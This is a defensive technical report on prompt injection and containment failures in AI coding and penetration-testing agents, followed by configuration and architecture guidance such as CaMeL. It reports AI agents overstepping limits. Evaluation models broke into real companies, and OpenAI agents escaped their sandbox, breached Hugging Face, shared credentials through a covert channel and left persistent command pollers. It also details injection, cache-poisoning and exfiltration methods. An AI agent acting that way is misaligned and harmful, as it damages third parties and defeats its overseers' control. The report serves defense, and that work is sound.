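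| Product | Text the attacker wrote | What leaked | Where it appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Review comment and workflow log | Rated it critical, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue | Added warnings to the model's instructions, paid $1,337 |
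| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden part of an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | A file in a pull request | Called it a known limitation of the design, paid $500 |

Anthropic scored its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. Guan gives no score for the other two.

In Anthropic's tool, the harness placed the title in the prompt unchanged, did not restrict the agent's tools and passed on every environment variable. It also required the model to answer in a structured format, but this did not prevent the leak. The model returned the stolen keys as the text of a security finding, which the harness published like any other.

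GitHub had given Copilot more protection than the other two vendors had given their agents. It removed secrets from the shell the agent used, scanned the agent's commits for credentials and limited its outbound access. The attack got past all three layers. Other processes on the same machine still held the secrets, and the shell could read them. The scanner detected tokens in their usual form but not after a simple change of encoding. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub because the agent has to deliver its work there, so the attacker could collect the credentials from the agent's own pull request.

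Copilot was also the only one of the three that needed someone at the project to act, by assigning the issue to it. The planted text was in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so that person saw only a harmless request.

Guan shows that the attacks worked but doesn't report how often, so nobody can use his results to compare the products. The attack on Anthropic's tool also requires the repository's maintainers to have overridden GitHub's default handling of secrets.

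The first fixes were narrow. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan says a different command would reveal the same information. He did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Google added warnings but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub's plans go further, with a roadmap for Actions that it had published in March and that included secrets with a limited scope and a firewall for outbound traffic, according to Techzine.

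Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that none of the vendors had issued an advisory or a CVE, the standard identifier that scanners and customers use to look up a known flaw, when the attack became public. Without a warning, a team that has pinned a tool to a vulnerable version will keep running it. Lyons adds that an attacker can afterwards restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the bot's comment, which is another reason to keep the full prompts on a separate machine.

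### Approvals that combine into a leak

Guan's attacks mostly exploited agents with too much access. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, looked at how harnesses decide that an action is safe. He tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in their default configurations, on those companies' own repositories. An outsider could begin an attack with a single issue, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*.

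Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a pull request that arrives with a tidy bug report containing a few commands. The harness approves the commands because they look safe, then posts their output in the public discussion, as it normally does. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they publish whatever the commands read. A filter that examines only the prompt would miss the problem, because it results from approving the commands and then publishing their output.

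Meged reported several such findings in the workflow that Anthropic runs on its Claude Code repository. Anthropic fixed each one and paid him for it. He learned from each fix what the company now treated as safe, so he knew where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets without writing anything, leaving a log entry or connecting to a server of his own. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a later flaw of this kind, in which the agent encoded data into requests to an attacker-controlled repository on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. A rule that approves a whole domain allows requests to that repository as well as to legitimate ones.

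Meged argues that paying for each bypass separately lets a vendor treat the matter as closed while the design that allowed the bypass remains. He does not call Anthropic's fixes careless. In Anthropic's case, several rounds of bypasses by the same researcher are good evidence for his argument. The claim that the whole industry shares the assumption is more tentative, because the published accounts describe fewer findings for the other two companies. That claim also comes from a company that sells automated penetration testing.

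The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI was simpler and more serious, and the advisory that covers it has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Meged used the settings that Google's documentation recommended for workflows that read untrusted input, but one of their restrictions did not take effect when the command ran. An operator who followed the documentation and read the configuration file would have believed the agent was restricted.

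OpenAI's case shows how a hand-off between stages can fail. Its workflow for spotting duplicate issues ran Codex more than once in a shared workspace. An attacker who hijacked one run through an issue could have it create a file that the next run would load as trusted context, even if that next run never read the issue. Codex's sandbox protected a list of paths, but such a list covers only the places its developers expected an attacker to use.

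The vendors have issued fixes. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Novee may not have attacked any of them. Meged wants harnesses to check again when a later stage uses something, because a label such as "read-only" describes the command, not what happens to its output. He advises teams to trace every path by which an agent's output, or any file it can change, reaches a stage with different permissions.

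### The unauthorised Cline release

In an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, such a hand-off probably led to a real release. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. They let any GitHub user start it and gave the agent a shell, according to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The job's access otherwise looked limited. It could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it received directly was an Anthropic API key.

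The job also shared a cache with the nightly release job. Workflows use GitHub's cache to save downloaded dependencies between runs, and any workflow can write to it, including one whose file never mentions it. Code running in the triage job could plant a dependency there for the release job to restore, as in the later TanStack attack, and the dependency would run in the job that held the publishing credentials. GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes old entries when the cache grows too large, so an attacker could fill the cache to force out the old entries and then replace them. The nightly credentials could also publish production releases, because the registries tie a token to a publisher or a package, not to a type of release.

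Adnan Khan (2026), who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that he tested the agent's part of the attack on a copy of the repository. Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He reported the flaw on 1 January and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, and the page did not list the one attackers could have taken. The next day someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

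On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours, and everyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The rest of the package was identical to the previous version, and Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. Rizwan calls the impact low, which is a fair description of what happened, but whoever held the token could have made the installation script do something much worse.

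Cline's post-mortem and its security advisory, listed in OSV, confirm the stolen token and the unauthorised release. How the intruder got the token is less certain. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the triage agent but presents no evidence that this intruder did it. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly runs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

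### A configuration procedure

The steps below are in the order an attack would reach them, and draw on Cline's repairs and the advice of Guan, Khan and Meged. Each step limits the damage if the earlier ones fail, so a team should keep the later steps even if an early one looks strong.

1. Decide who may start the agent. This prevents a stranger from running it at will and trying again until an attack works. Anthropic's documentation for its review tool recommends the GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval for all external contributors. The maintainer should read the raw text, because the Copilot attack relied on text that GitHub does not display. Issues and comments need their own restriction, and a bot that exists to answer strangers will have to accept them, which puts more weight on the remaining steps. To check this step, search the workflow files for settings that admit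 every user. Then open an issue, a comment and a pull request from an account with no role in the project, and see whether the agent starts.

2. Give the job that reads outsiders' text a read-only token and only the tools it needs. This prevents a hijacked agent from pushing code, approving a change or hiding data in a commit. The harness should list the permitted tools, because a list of forbidden commands will miss some that do the same thing. Most reviewers can work without a shell. Cline's token could not change the code, yet the shell still gave an attacker a path to the cache. To check, have the job try to push a commit, post a comment and run a command in a test copy of the repository. All three attempts should fail.

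3. Keep secrets out of that job. A hijacked agent can't leak a credential that isn't there. The model's API key is the awkward one, since the agent can't work without it. A small relay service outside the runner can hold the key, add it to each request and cap the spending. The job still has to identify itself to the relay, so whatever it uses for that should expire with the job and be useless anywhere else. Removing the key from the agent's shell is not enough if another process on the runner has it. To check, inspect the environment of every process, not only the shell's, and search the disk for credential files that earlier steps left behind.

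4. Post the results from a separate job. This prevents a hijacked agent from using the permission to comment or apply labels. The posting job should run the maintainers' code from the main branch, call no model and hold a token that can only comment. It has to treat the reviewer's result file as untrusted, because a stranger may have influenced every word of it. To check, confirm that the posting job never fetches the proposed change and never executes anything from the result file. Then give it a malformed file and make sure that it stops.

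5. Restrict the results to fixed fields. This prevents the review from carrying stolen data or instructions for the next tool. A structured format does not do this alone, as the leak from Anthropic's tool showed, because a free-text field can hold anything. The posting job should accept a file path that exists in the change, a line number within that file, and a severity and type of flaw from fixed lists, and then write the comment from a template. Contributors lose the model's explanation, which is a real cost. A team can keep the explanation in a private report for maintainers, or publish it once it is sure that the reading job can reach nothing confidential. To check, put a made-up password in each field and see whether any of it appears in the comment or the log. Fixed fields can't stop a deceived model from reporting no findings at all.

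6. Start every stage in a fresh workspace. This prevents the hand-off that affected Codex, in which one run's files became the next run's instructions, and the one that exposed Cline's release job. Only the checked result fields should pass from one stage to the next. Jobs that hold publishing credentials should not restore anything from a shared cache, even though builds will take longer. Cline has removed the cache from all of these jobs. Because a workflow can write to the cache without mentioning it, searching the triage workflow for cache commands proves nothing, and the team has to look at what the release job restores. A direct test is to leave a harmless marker file and a marker cache entry in the reviewing stage, then look for both in every later stage.

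7. Replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. This prevents an intruder from using a stolen token days later, as happened to Cline. The company now publishes to npm through OpenID Connect, in which the workflow proves its identity to the registry for each release and no long-lived token exists. Each release also carries a signed record of the workflow run that built it. Neither measure would stop an attacker whose code is already running inside the release job, and the signed record would look genuine, so this step can't replace the previous one. Nightly builds should use a separate package and publisher, so that their credentials can't publish a production release. To check, try the old credential after revoking it and confirm that the registry refuses it. A dashboard that lists no active tokens misled Cline.

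These checks examine one setting at a time, but the Gemini flaw and the Anthropic leaks both occurred under settings that looked correct, so the whole workflow needs a live test. *GitInject* (2026) describes an open-source framework that creates temporary repositories and triggers real workflow runs in them, whereas earlier benchmarks for agents simulated the tool calls. A live run would reveal a restriction that the configuration file contains but the runner ignores. The test repository should hold decoy credentials, and the team should search for them, in plain and encoded form, in comments, logs, commits, caches and outbound requests. The team should repeat the test whenever it updates the agent or the workflow, because a fix can change what the harness allows or blocks.

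## Penetration-testing agents: attacks from the target and actions outside the authorised scope

Whoever controls the target of a penetration-testing agent chooses the target's replies and can change them after each request, whereas a hostile pull request stays the same until its author edits it. The agent also has attack tools and permission to use them, so if it attacks the wrong machine, it could break into the systems of an organisation that never agreed to a test.

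Both risks grow with the size of the network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents alongside ten human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 hosts. On a network that large, any machine could hold a trap, and some may lead to systems that belong to someone else.

Penetration testing also makes hostile material harder to recognise. A code reviewer rarely has a good reason to run a command it finds in a stranger's text, but a penetration tester is looking for leaked passwords, exposed scripts and clues to an exploit.

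### A web server that hijacked its tester

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed how a web server could hijack CAI, an open-source framework for security-testing agents. The agent had instructions to exploit any vulnerability it found. The server returned a page that was labelled as vulnerable and contained an encoded command. The agent decoded the command and treated it as proof of the vulnerability. Running the command would have given the server control of the agent's machine, but the researchers intercepted it just before it ran, less than 20 seconds after first contact. In another demonstration, the agent sent its environment variables, including an API key, to the server.

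The harness had labelled the server's reply as data, but this did not stop the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the label made the attack more convincing because it led the model to treat the reply as trustworthy. This is only a possible explanation, because they report no comparison without the label.

Each of 14 variants of the attack was tried ten times against unprotected agents, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%). The paper also gives a 100% success rate, which counts variants rather than attempts.

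They then added four layers of protection. The first runs the agent's commands in containers, separate from the tester's own machine. The second checks web responses, blocks known injection patterns and labels the rest as data. The third stops the agent from writing scripts that decode and run hidden commands. The fourth checks the model's input and output, mostly for fixed patterns, and uses AI analysis for harder cases.

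With these layers in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, which shows that the repair works against attacks the researchers already knew about. They did not report a test in which an attacker revised the attacks to get past the new checks. Every variant had originally got past an older set of guardrails, which better indicates what a persistent attacker could do. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops CAI, and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile. They also claim a false-positive rate below 0.1% but do not describe the test behind it. Testers would need those details because real targets often contain harmless text that resembles an attack.

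### Ordinary files were enough to compromise ARTEX

A target can also get its code to run without giving the agent any instructions. The best evidence comes from ARTEX, an open-source framework in which the operator sets a goal and several agents plan and carry out the attack. Its author published it in July 2026 for authorised testing, but attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The author made the project closed-source after CrowdStrike reported in October that an attacker had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. Copies still circulate, and the FBI warned about the tool in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

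The security company NebuSec built decoy web services that imitated corporate systems and sent ARTEX to attack them. The Japanese technology site @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* gives these results:

| Test | Attempts | Times the target's code or command ran |
|---|---|---|
| Six decoys, agent using a DeepSeek model | 18 | 18 |
| The same six decoys, agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 15 |
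| A seventh decoy, added later | 8 | 8 |
| Direct prompt injection | 8 | 0 |
| Command injection (data crafted so that a program runs part of it as a command) | 17 | 0 |

In the 33 successful runs on the first six decoys, the code ran as root, the account with full control of ARTEX's container. The fastest success took 27 seconds.

The decoys exploited the agent's trust in three ways. One used a flaw in a utility that the agent ran to reconstruct an exposed code repository, and this worked in all six runs. Others relied on ordinary file handling, running the target's code when the agent loaded a backup or imported a module. The third kind offered working credentials or API access as a reason to run an outside program, and the agent ran it despite recognising the danger.

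A buyer who tested ARTEX only for prompt injection could therefore have concluded that it was safe. Even for prompt injection, zero successes in eight attempts is weak evidence, because so few attempts cannot rule out a substantial success rate. The agent downloaded only seven of the eight prompts, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). CAI's 91.4% came from a different test with different prompts, so the contrast does not show that newer agents have become resistant.

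Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, compromised ARTEX by a different method. The agent first refused to run a script from Baldur's server because it judged the script unsafe. The server then returned misleading errors that made the task look like normal troubleshooting, and the agent ran the script. Baldur documented only one run with one model, but that is enough to show that a refusal may not last when the target can keep replying. Slides titled *red teaming the ai red team* describe a similar attack on another framework, PentAGI, in which the attacker used a plausible story around a program instead of a prompt injection.

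NebuSec chose the decoys itself and gave the two models different tasks, so its results can't be used to rank the models or predict how often ARTEX would fail against real targets. Outside the laboratory, NebuSec put its decoys on the public internet in November and confirmed five sessions in which a visiting agent's machine gave it remote control, two of them from ARTEX. These sessions did not have root access, and NebuSec did not confirm that it had reached the underlying machines.

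ARTEX's design made each of the laboratory compromises more serious. Its backend, its workers (the agents that carry out individual tasks) and every command they generated ran as root in one shared container. The container also held the model's API key, the database password and the key that signs logins to the operator's console, and it had unrestricted outbound access. The database stores the vulnerabilities and credentials that the agents have found, so an attacker who stole it from a professional tester could learn a client's weaknesses.

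ARTEX's workers run in parallel, three at a time by default, and can't warn each other immediately. In NebuSec's test, one worker recorded a warning about a dangerous file, and another loaded the same file. Some agents reported the compromise of their own container as a vulnerability in the target, so the operator would get a false finding and no alarm about the container.

An authorised tester may meet such traps because the client set them to defend its own network. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) describes 15 techniques for protecting systems against attacking agents, including one that gets the agent to run untrusted code. The researchers released a tool that adds traps automatically, and a client that uses it may forget to tell its penetration testers.

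### Agents that attacked the wrong organisation

The scope of a penetration test is the systems the client has authorised the tester to attack, along with any limits on methods and times. In NebuSec's first 36 runs, ARTEX went outside its scope in 2 of the 18 runs with DeepSeek and 4 of the 18 with GPT-5.6. In those runs, workers explored ARTEX's own internal network and tried to log in to its database, or contacted real outside domains and cloud services.

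A code review by Café Security Research found a likely reason. According to The Hacker News, ARTEX enforces scope only on its own records, not on the commands its agents run. ARTEX also skips its engine's approval step for every agent. An operator could therefore see a correct list of targets on screen while an agent attacked something else.

In November 2026, WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had broken into an internal sales application, according to Help Net Security. The agent had left its isolated environment while the researcher was running benchmark tests. WorkOS was slow to detect the intrusion. The researcher deleted the customer data that the agent had taken.

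Specialist evaluators and large AI companies have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into fictional companies' systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could search.

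Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access at three organisations:

- In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to go further.
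- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

The false statement in the prompt helped cause the harm, because the models used it to explain away signs that their targets were real. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That is plausible, but Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs against the first company even after recognising that the system was real, so a clearer prompt might not have stopped it in those runs.

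The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in July, during the review prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI. By the time Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first evidence. It has since promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts and closer checks on outside evaluators.

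OpenAI ran its agents in containers without direct internet access, but they obtained software through Artifactory, a package service inside the company's research network that could reach the internet. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet themselves. They found exposed passwords and keys belonging to Hugging Face users, then broke into the site's production systems, apparently to find answers to the test. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private repositories.

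The agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to and no hostile target had misled them. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. Limiting time and attempts is therefore a useful safety control, and it also saves money.

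OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment, required every workload to run in a small virtual machine, and initially blocked all outbound access. For the longer term, it assumes that attackers or agents will compromise individual services, and plans to add independent layers of protection so that one failure does not expose the whole network.

### Let the network enforce the scope

The prompt should state the scope accurately, because a clear prompt reduces mistakes. In preliminary experiments on its own models after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut agents' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. Each run still has some chance of failure, and a hostile target can feed the agent text that contradicts the prompt.

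A firewall outside the agent's machine should block all traffic except to authorised addresses, and the agent should hold no credentials that could change the firewall. OpenAI's agents obtained this kind of access during the incident and created public load balancers, which may have exposed part of the internal research network to the internet.

Somebody has to check the firewall's list of allowed addresses with the client before the test. Baldur's attack started with a lookalike subdomain that Baldur had given to ARTEX as a target, so a firewall that copied its list from the agent's targets would have let the traffic through. Several customers of a hosting company can share one address, so for web targets a proxy should check the host name as well. The list should expire when the test ends, because cloud providers reassign addresses.

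Any service the agent can use is a possible way out of the test environment, even if the operator considers it internal. The safest approach is to install the necessary tools before the test. If the agent needs more packages, it can get them from a read-only copy of the package repository that contains only approved packages. This copy should not be shared with other runs or have a route to the internet.

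A firewall that restricts the agent's own traffic doesn't stop it from sending traffic onward from an authorised machine it has taken over. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they used an application on Modal, a cloud service, as a relay to reach Hugging Face. In a test environment, the operator should restrict outbound traffic from the targets too. This may be impossible on a client's live network, so the harness should require a person's approval before the agent uses a captured machine to reach another one or tries a credential on a new service. Waiting for approval slows the test, but these steps are the most likely to take it into somebody else's system.

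The firewall also can't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable actions against an authorised machine. If the client has forbidden deleting data or overloading a server, the harness must omit the tools that do those things or require approval for each use. Giving the agent a shell makes such limits hard to enforce. If a production system is fragile, the client may do better to provide a copy for testing.

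Before each test, the operator should try to reach one of its own unlisted machines from the agent's shell and through every service the agent can use. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the internet paths in advance could have revealed its problem. The operator should also run the check during the test, since configurations change and the agent may open a new path.

### Use workers that have nothing to steal

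A tester has to open files from hostile systems, so the operator should expect some of those files to run code. NebuSec recommends opening them away from the main agent, without root privileges, in disposable sandboxes that contain no secrets. With this design, the target's code might still have executed in most of NebuSec's 36 runs, but it would have found no API keys or database password and could not have taken over the other workers. The next section covers the general architecture of such sandboxes.

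In penetration testing, workers need some credentials because they have to try the ones they find. The harness can keep these in a separate store and give a worker one credential for one authorised system at a time. An attacker using a hostile file could then steal that credential but not the client's whole collection. Workers should add findings to the database through a narrow interface that doesn't let them read other clients' records.

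When disposable workers are deleted, their shared storage has to be deleted too. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the workers but keeping that cache would still have allowed later agents to regain access this way.

### Make one warning stop the other workers

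When one worker identifies a dangerous file, the harness should immediately stop every other worker from opening it. The harness can recognise exact copies by their cryptographic hash, but a target can easily serve a slightly different file to each worker, so it is safer to pause all work on the system that supplied the file until a person has looked at it. The whole test should stop if there are signs that the tester's own environment is compromised or that traffic has left the authorised scope.

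A target could abuse this by setting off false warnings to interrupt the test. In an authorised test, this delays the work, and the client can usually help resolve it. If interruptions become frequent, the operator can narrow the rule for that target, but should do so deliberately and keep the complete halt for traffic outside the scope.

The harness should pass warnings between workers in fixed fields, because a free-text channel between them could spread the problem that the warnings are supposed to contain. OpenAI's agents used Artifactory as a message board to share stolen credentials and working attacks.

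### Rehearse the stop before it is needed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory failed under the load, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

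The staff on duty in June had correctly identified the source of the scan, but they had no rule that such a scan was enough reason to stop the test. An operator should write these rules before the test and let anyone on duty, or the harness itself, apply them without asking permission. The test should always stop after contact with an unauthorised system, an attempt to reach the tester's own infrastructure, or the discovery of an account that nobody on the team created. It should restart only after somebody has explained the event and checked that the same route is closed. OpenAI closed the route it had found in early July, but agents soon found another through the same service, which suggests that replacing the service would have been safer than repairing it.

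Stopping the agent's process may not stop the attack. At Hugging Face, the agents had installed a program that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds, so it could run without the agent that installed it. The stop procedure has to cut the network first, then revoke credentials and remove anything the agent left on the targets. The harness should therefore record every change the agent makes to a target. If the agent has entered someone else's system, the operator should save the evidence and tell the owner quickly, even before the investigation is complete.

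Finding every running copy can take longer than expected. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the attack, but it found one more copy and shut it down on 29 July. A small testing team has fewer places to look but may still have scheduled jobs, forgotten cloud machines or a second operator using the same key.

For a rehearsal, the team should place a decoy outside the authorised scope and open the firewall to that address only. The team then lets an agent contact the decoy and measures how long it takes to detect the contact, stop every worker and invalidate the credentials. Afterwards, someone who did not run the exercise should look for processes that are still running and try the old credentials.

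## Designing the pipeline so that a deceived model can do little harm

A designer can make the model harder to deceive, or limit the harm it can do once deceived. Most teams start with the first approach, because they can add a filter or a warning without rebuilding anything. These additions stop many attacks, but an attacker who finds the right wording can get past them. Limits that ordinary software enforces still apply after the model has been deceived.

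### Defences inside and around the model

Developers train models to rank instructions, with the operator's first, the user's second and text from tools last. Maloyan and Namiot report that one training method, SecAlign, cut attack success from 96% to 2%. They also cite Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 blocked 88% of injections in the company's own tests. The other 12% succeeded, and an attacker on a public project can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time.

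A harness can also mark untrusted text with delimiters, encode it, or repeat the task after it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) note that such methods rely on the model's learned behaviour, so they guarantee nothing. The same is true of written warnings. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), an instruction not to execute scripts from the repository cut attack success from 25.7% to 10.2% at one entry point. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that security rules made coding agents raise more warnings but did not consistently reduce successful attacks. The agents often warned while the malicious code was running, or afterwards.

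An injection filter checks text before the main model reads it. In their review, Maloyan and Namiot list six such detectors, each of which had reportedly let through fewer than 12% of attacks. Adaptive attacks got past them 78% to 93% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments for the review, and the bypass figures come from the study of 12 defences that Willison reported. The review covers 18 defences according to its abstract but 12 according to its list of contributions.

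Those attackers had large resources and full knowledge of each defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who could see only whether an attempt had worked. PIGuard, one of the six detectors, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. In Maloyan and Namiot's review, the figure for PIGuard is 89%. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a filter's score means little without a description of the attacker.

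*CodeSentinel* (2026) describes a filter that finds and rewrites suspicious parts of code before the model reads it. The filter checks one piece of context at a time, so it does not fully handle an attack spread over many files. Rewriting also changes the evidence, which matters more in security review than in programming assistance.

Filters and training still reduce the number of attacks that the rest of the system has to withstand, and a filter's alerts can show that somebody is attacking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping detection but designing the architecture on the assumption that detection will fail. AutoDojo's results support this. Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent, only Progent held up when the attacks adapted. Progent restricts which tools the agent may call, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

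### Six patterns for separating text from actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that after a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper offers six patterns that follow this rule to different degrees. The examples in this table apply the patterns to security work.

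| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | An assistant chooses one of ten prepared log queries | Get the wrong query chosen, by influencing the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Fetch an alert, look up the machine, open a ticket | Change what the ticket says |
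| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted result, which other software combines | One reader for each submitted file | Mislead the reader of their own file |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | A reader extracts addresses from a malware report | Supply a false address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less readers | An analyst's one-off question about a month of logs | Corrupt the values the program handles |
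| Context minimisation | The harness deletes text once the model no longer needs it | The harness drops a visitor's message before the model writes the reply | Influence whatever the model derived before the deletion |

Several of these patterns depend on a reader that has no tools and can return only fixed fields, like those recommended earlier for review comments. Constrained decoding, which blocks any output that doesn't fit the required format, keeps the reader from adding sentences of its own. A hijacked reader can't pass on an instruction through a number or a choice from a list.

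Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a programming agent that reads other people's documentation. They reject a design that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, partly because a hijacked agent could add a malicious package to the code and wait for the user to install it. Allowing only trusted sources is safer but makes the agent much less useful. In the safest of their designs, a model without tools converts the documentation into a strict description of the library's functions, with method names limited to 30 characters, for example. The programming agent sees only that description, so it can't use the documentation's explanations or sample code.

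A security reviewer couldn't work from such a description, because the flaw is usually inside the function. The reviewer has to read everything, so the designer must restrict what it can output.

### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text can't change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines planning in advance with a reader that has no tools. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of yesterday's failed logins to be sent to the incident team. A planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to fetch the log entries, have a second model summarise them and send the summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The second model reads the entries but can't call tools, and the planner never receives its output.

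An outsider who plants an instruction in a user name can't add a step to this program, but can still affect the data it handles. If the program took the recipient's address from the logs, for example, planted text could supply the attacker's address. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the operator's policy, though the summary may still be false.

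Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the benchmark's tasks. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for a version in which several agents share the work. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and in 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately.

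The models behind this average differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The experiment used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the last result does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune to stronger ones. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so they measured only the benefit of planning first.

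CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before it saw any data. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, because CaMeL has to write a program where an ordinary agent would choose a tool.

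### Untrusted text that turns into an instruction

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the October tests exploited a hand-off between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One reads a database of job applicants, an orchestrator has the data summarised, and a third agent sends the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database did not change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent then sent the data to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

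Security scanners often use a similar chain of agents, in which one maps the project, another looks for flaws and a third writes patches. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. If the agents are flexible enough and any tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each hand-off between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output, and the receiving planner can use the values without seeing them. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but its completion rate on AssetOpsBench tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separately protected agents. The current interpreter can miss a dependency if an untrusted value affects a result only by deciding which branch of the program runs.

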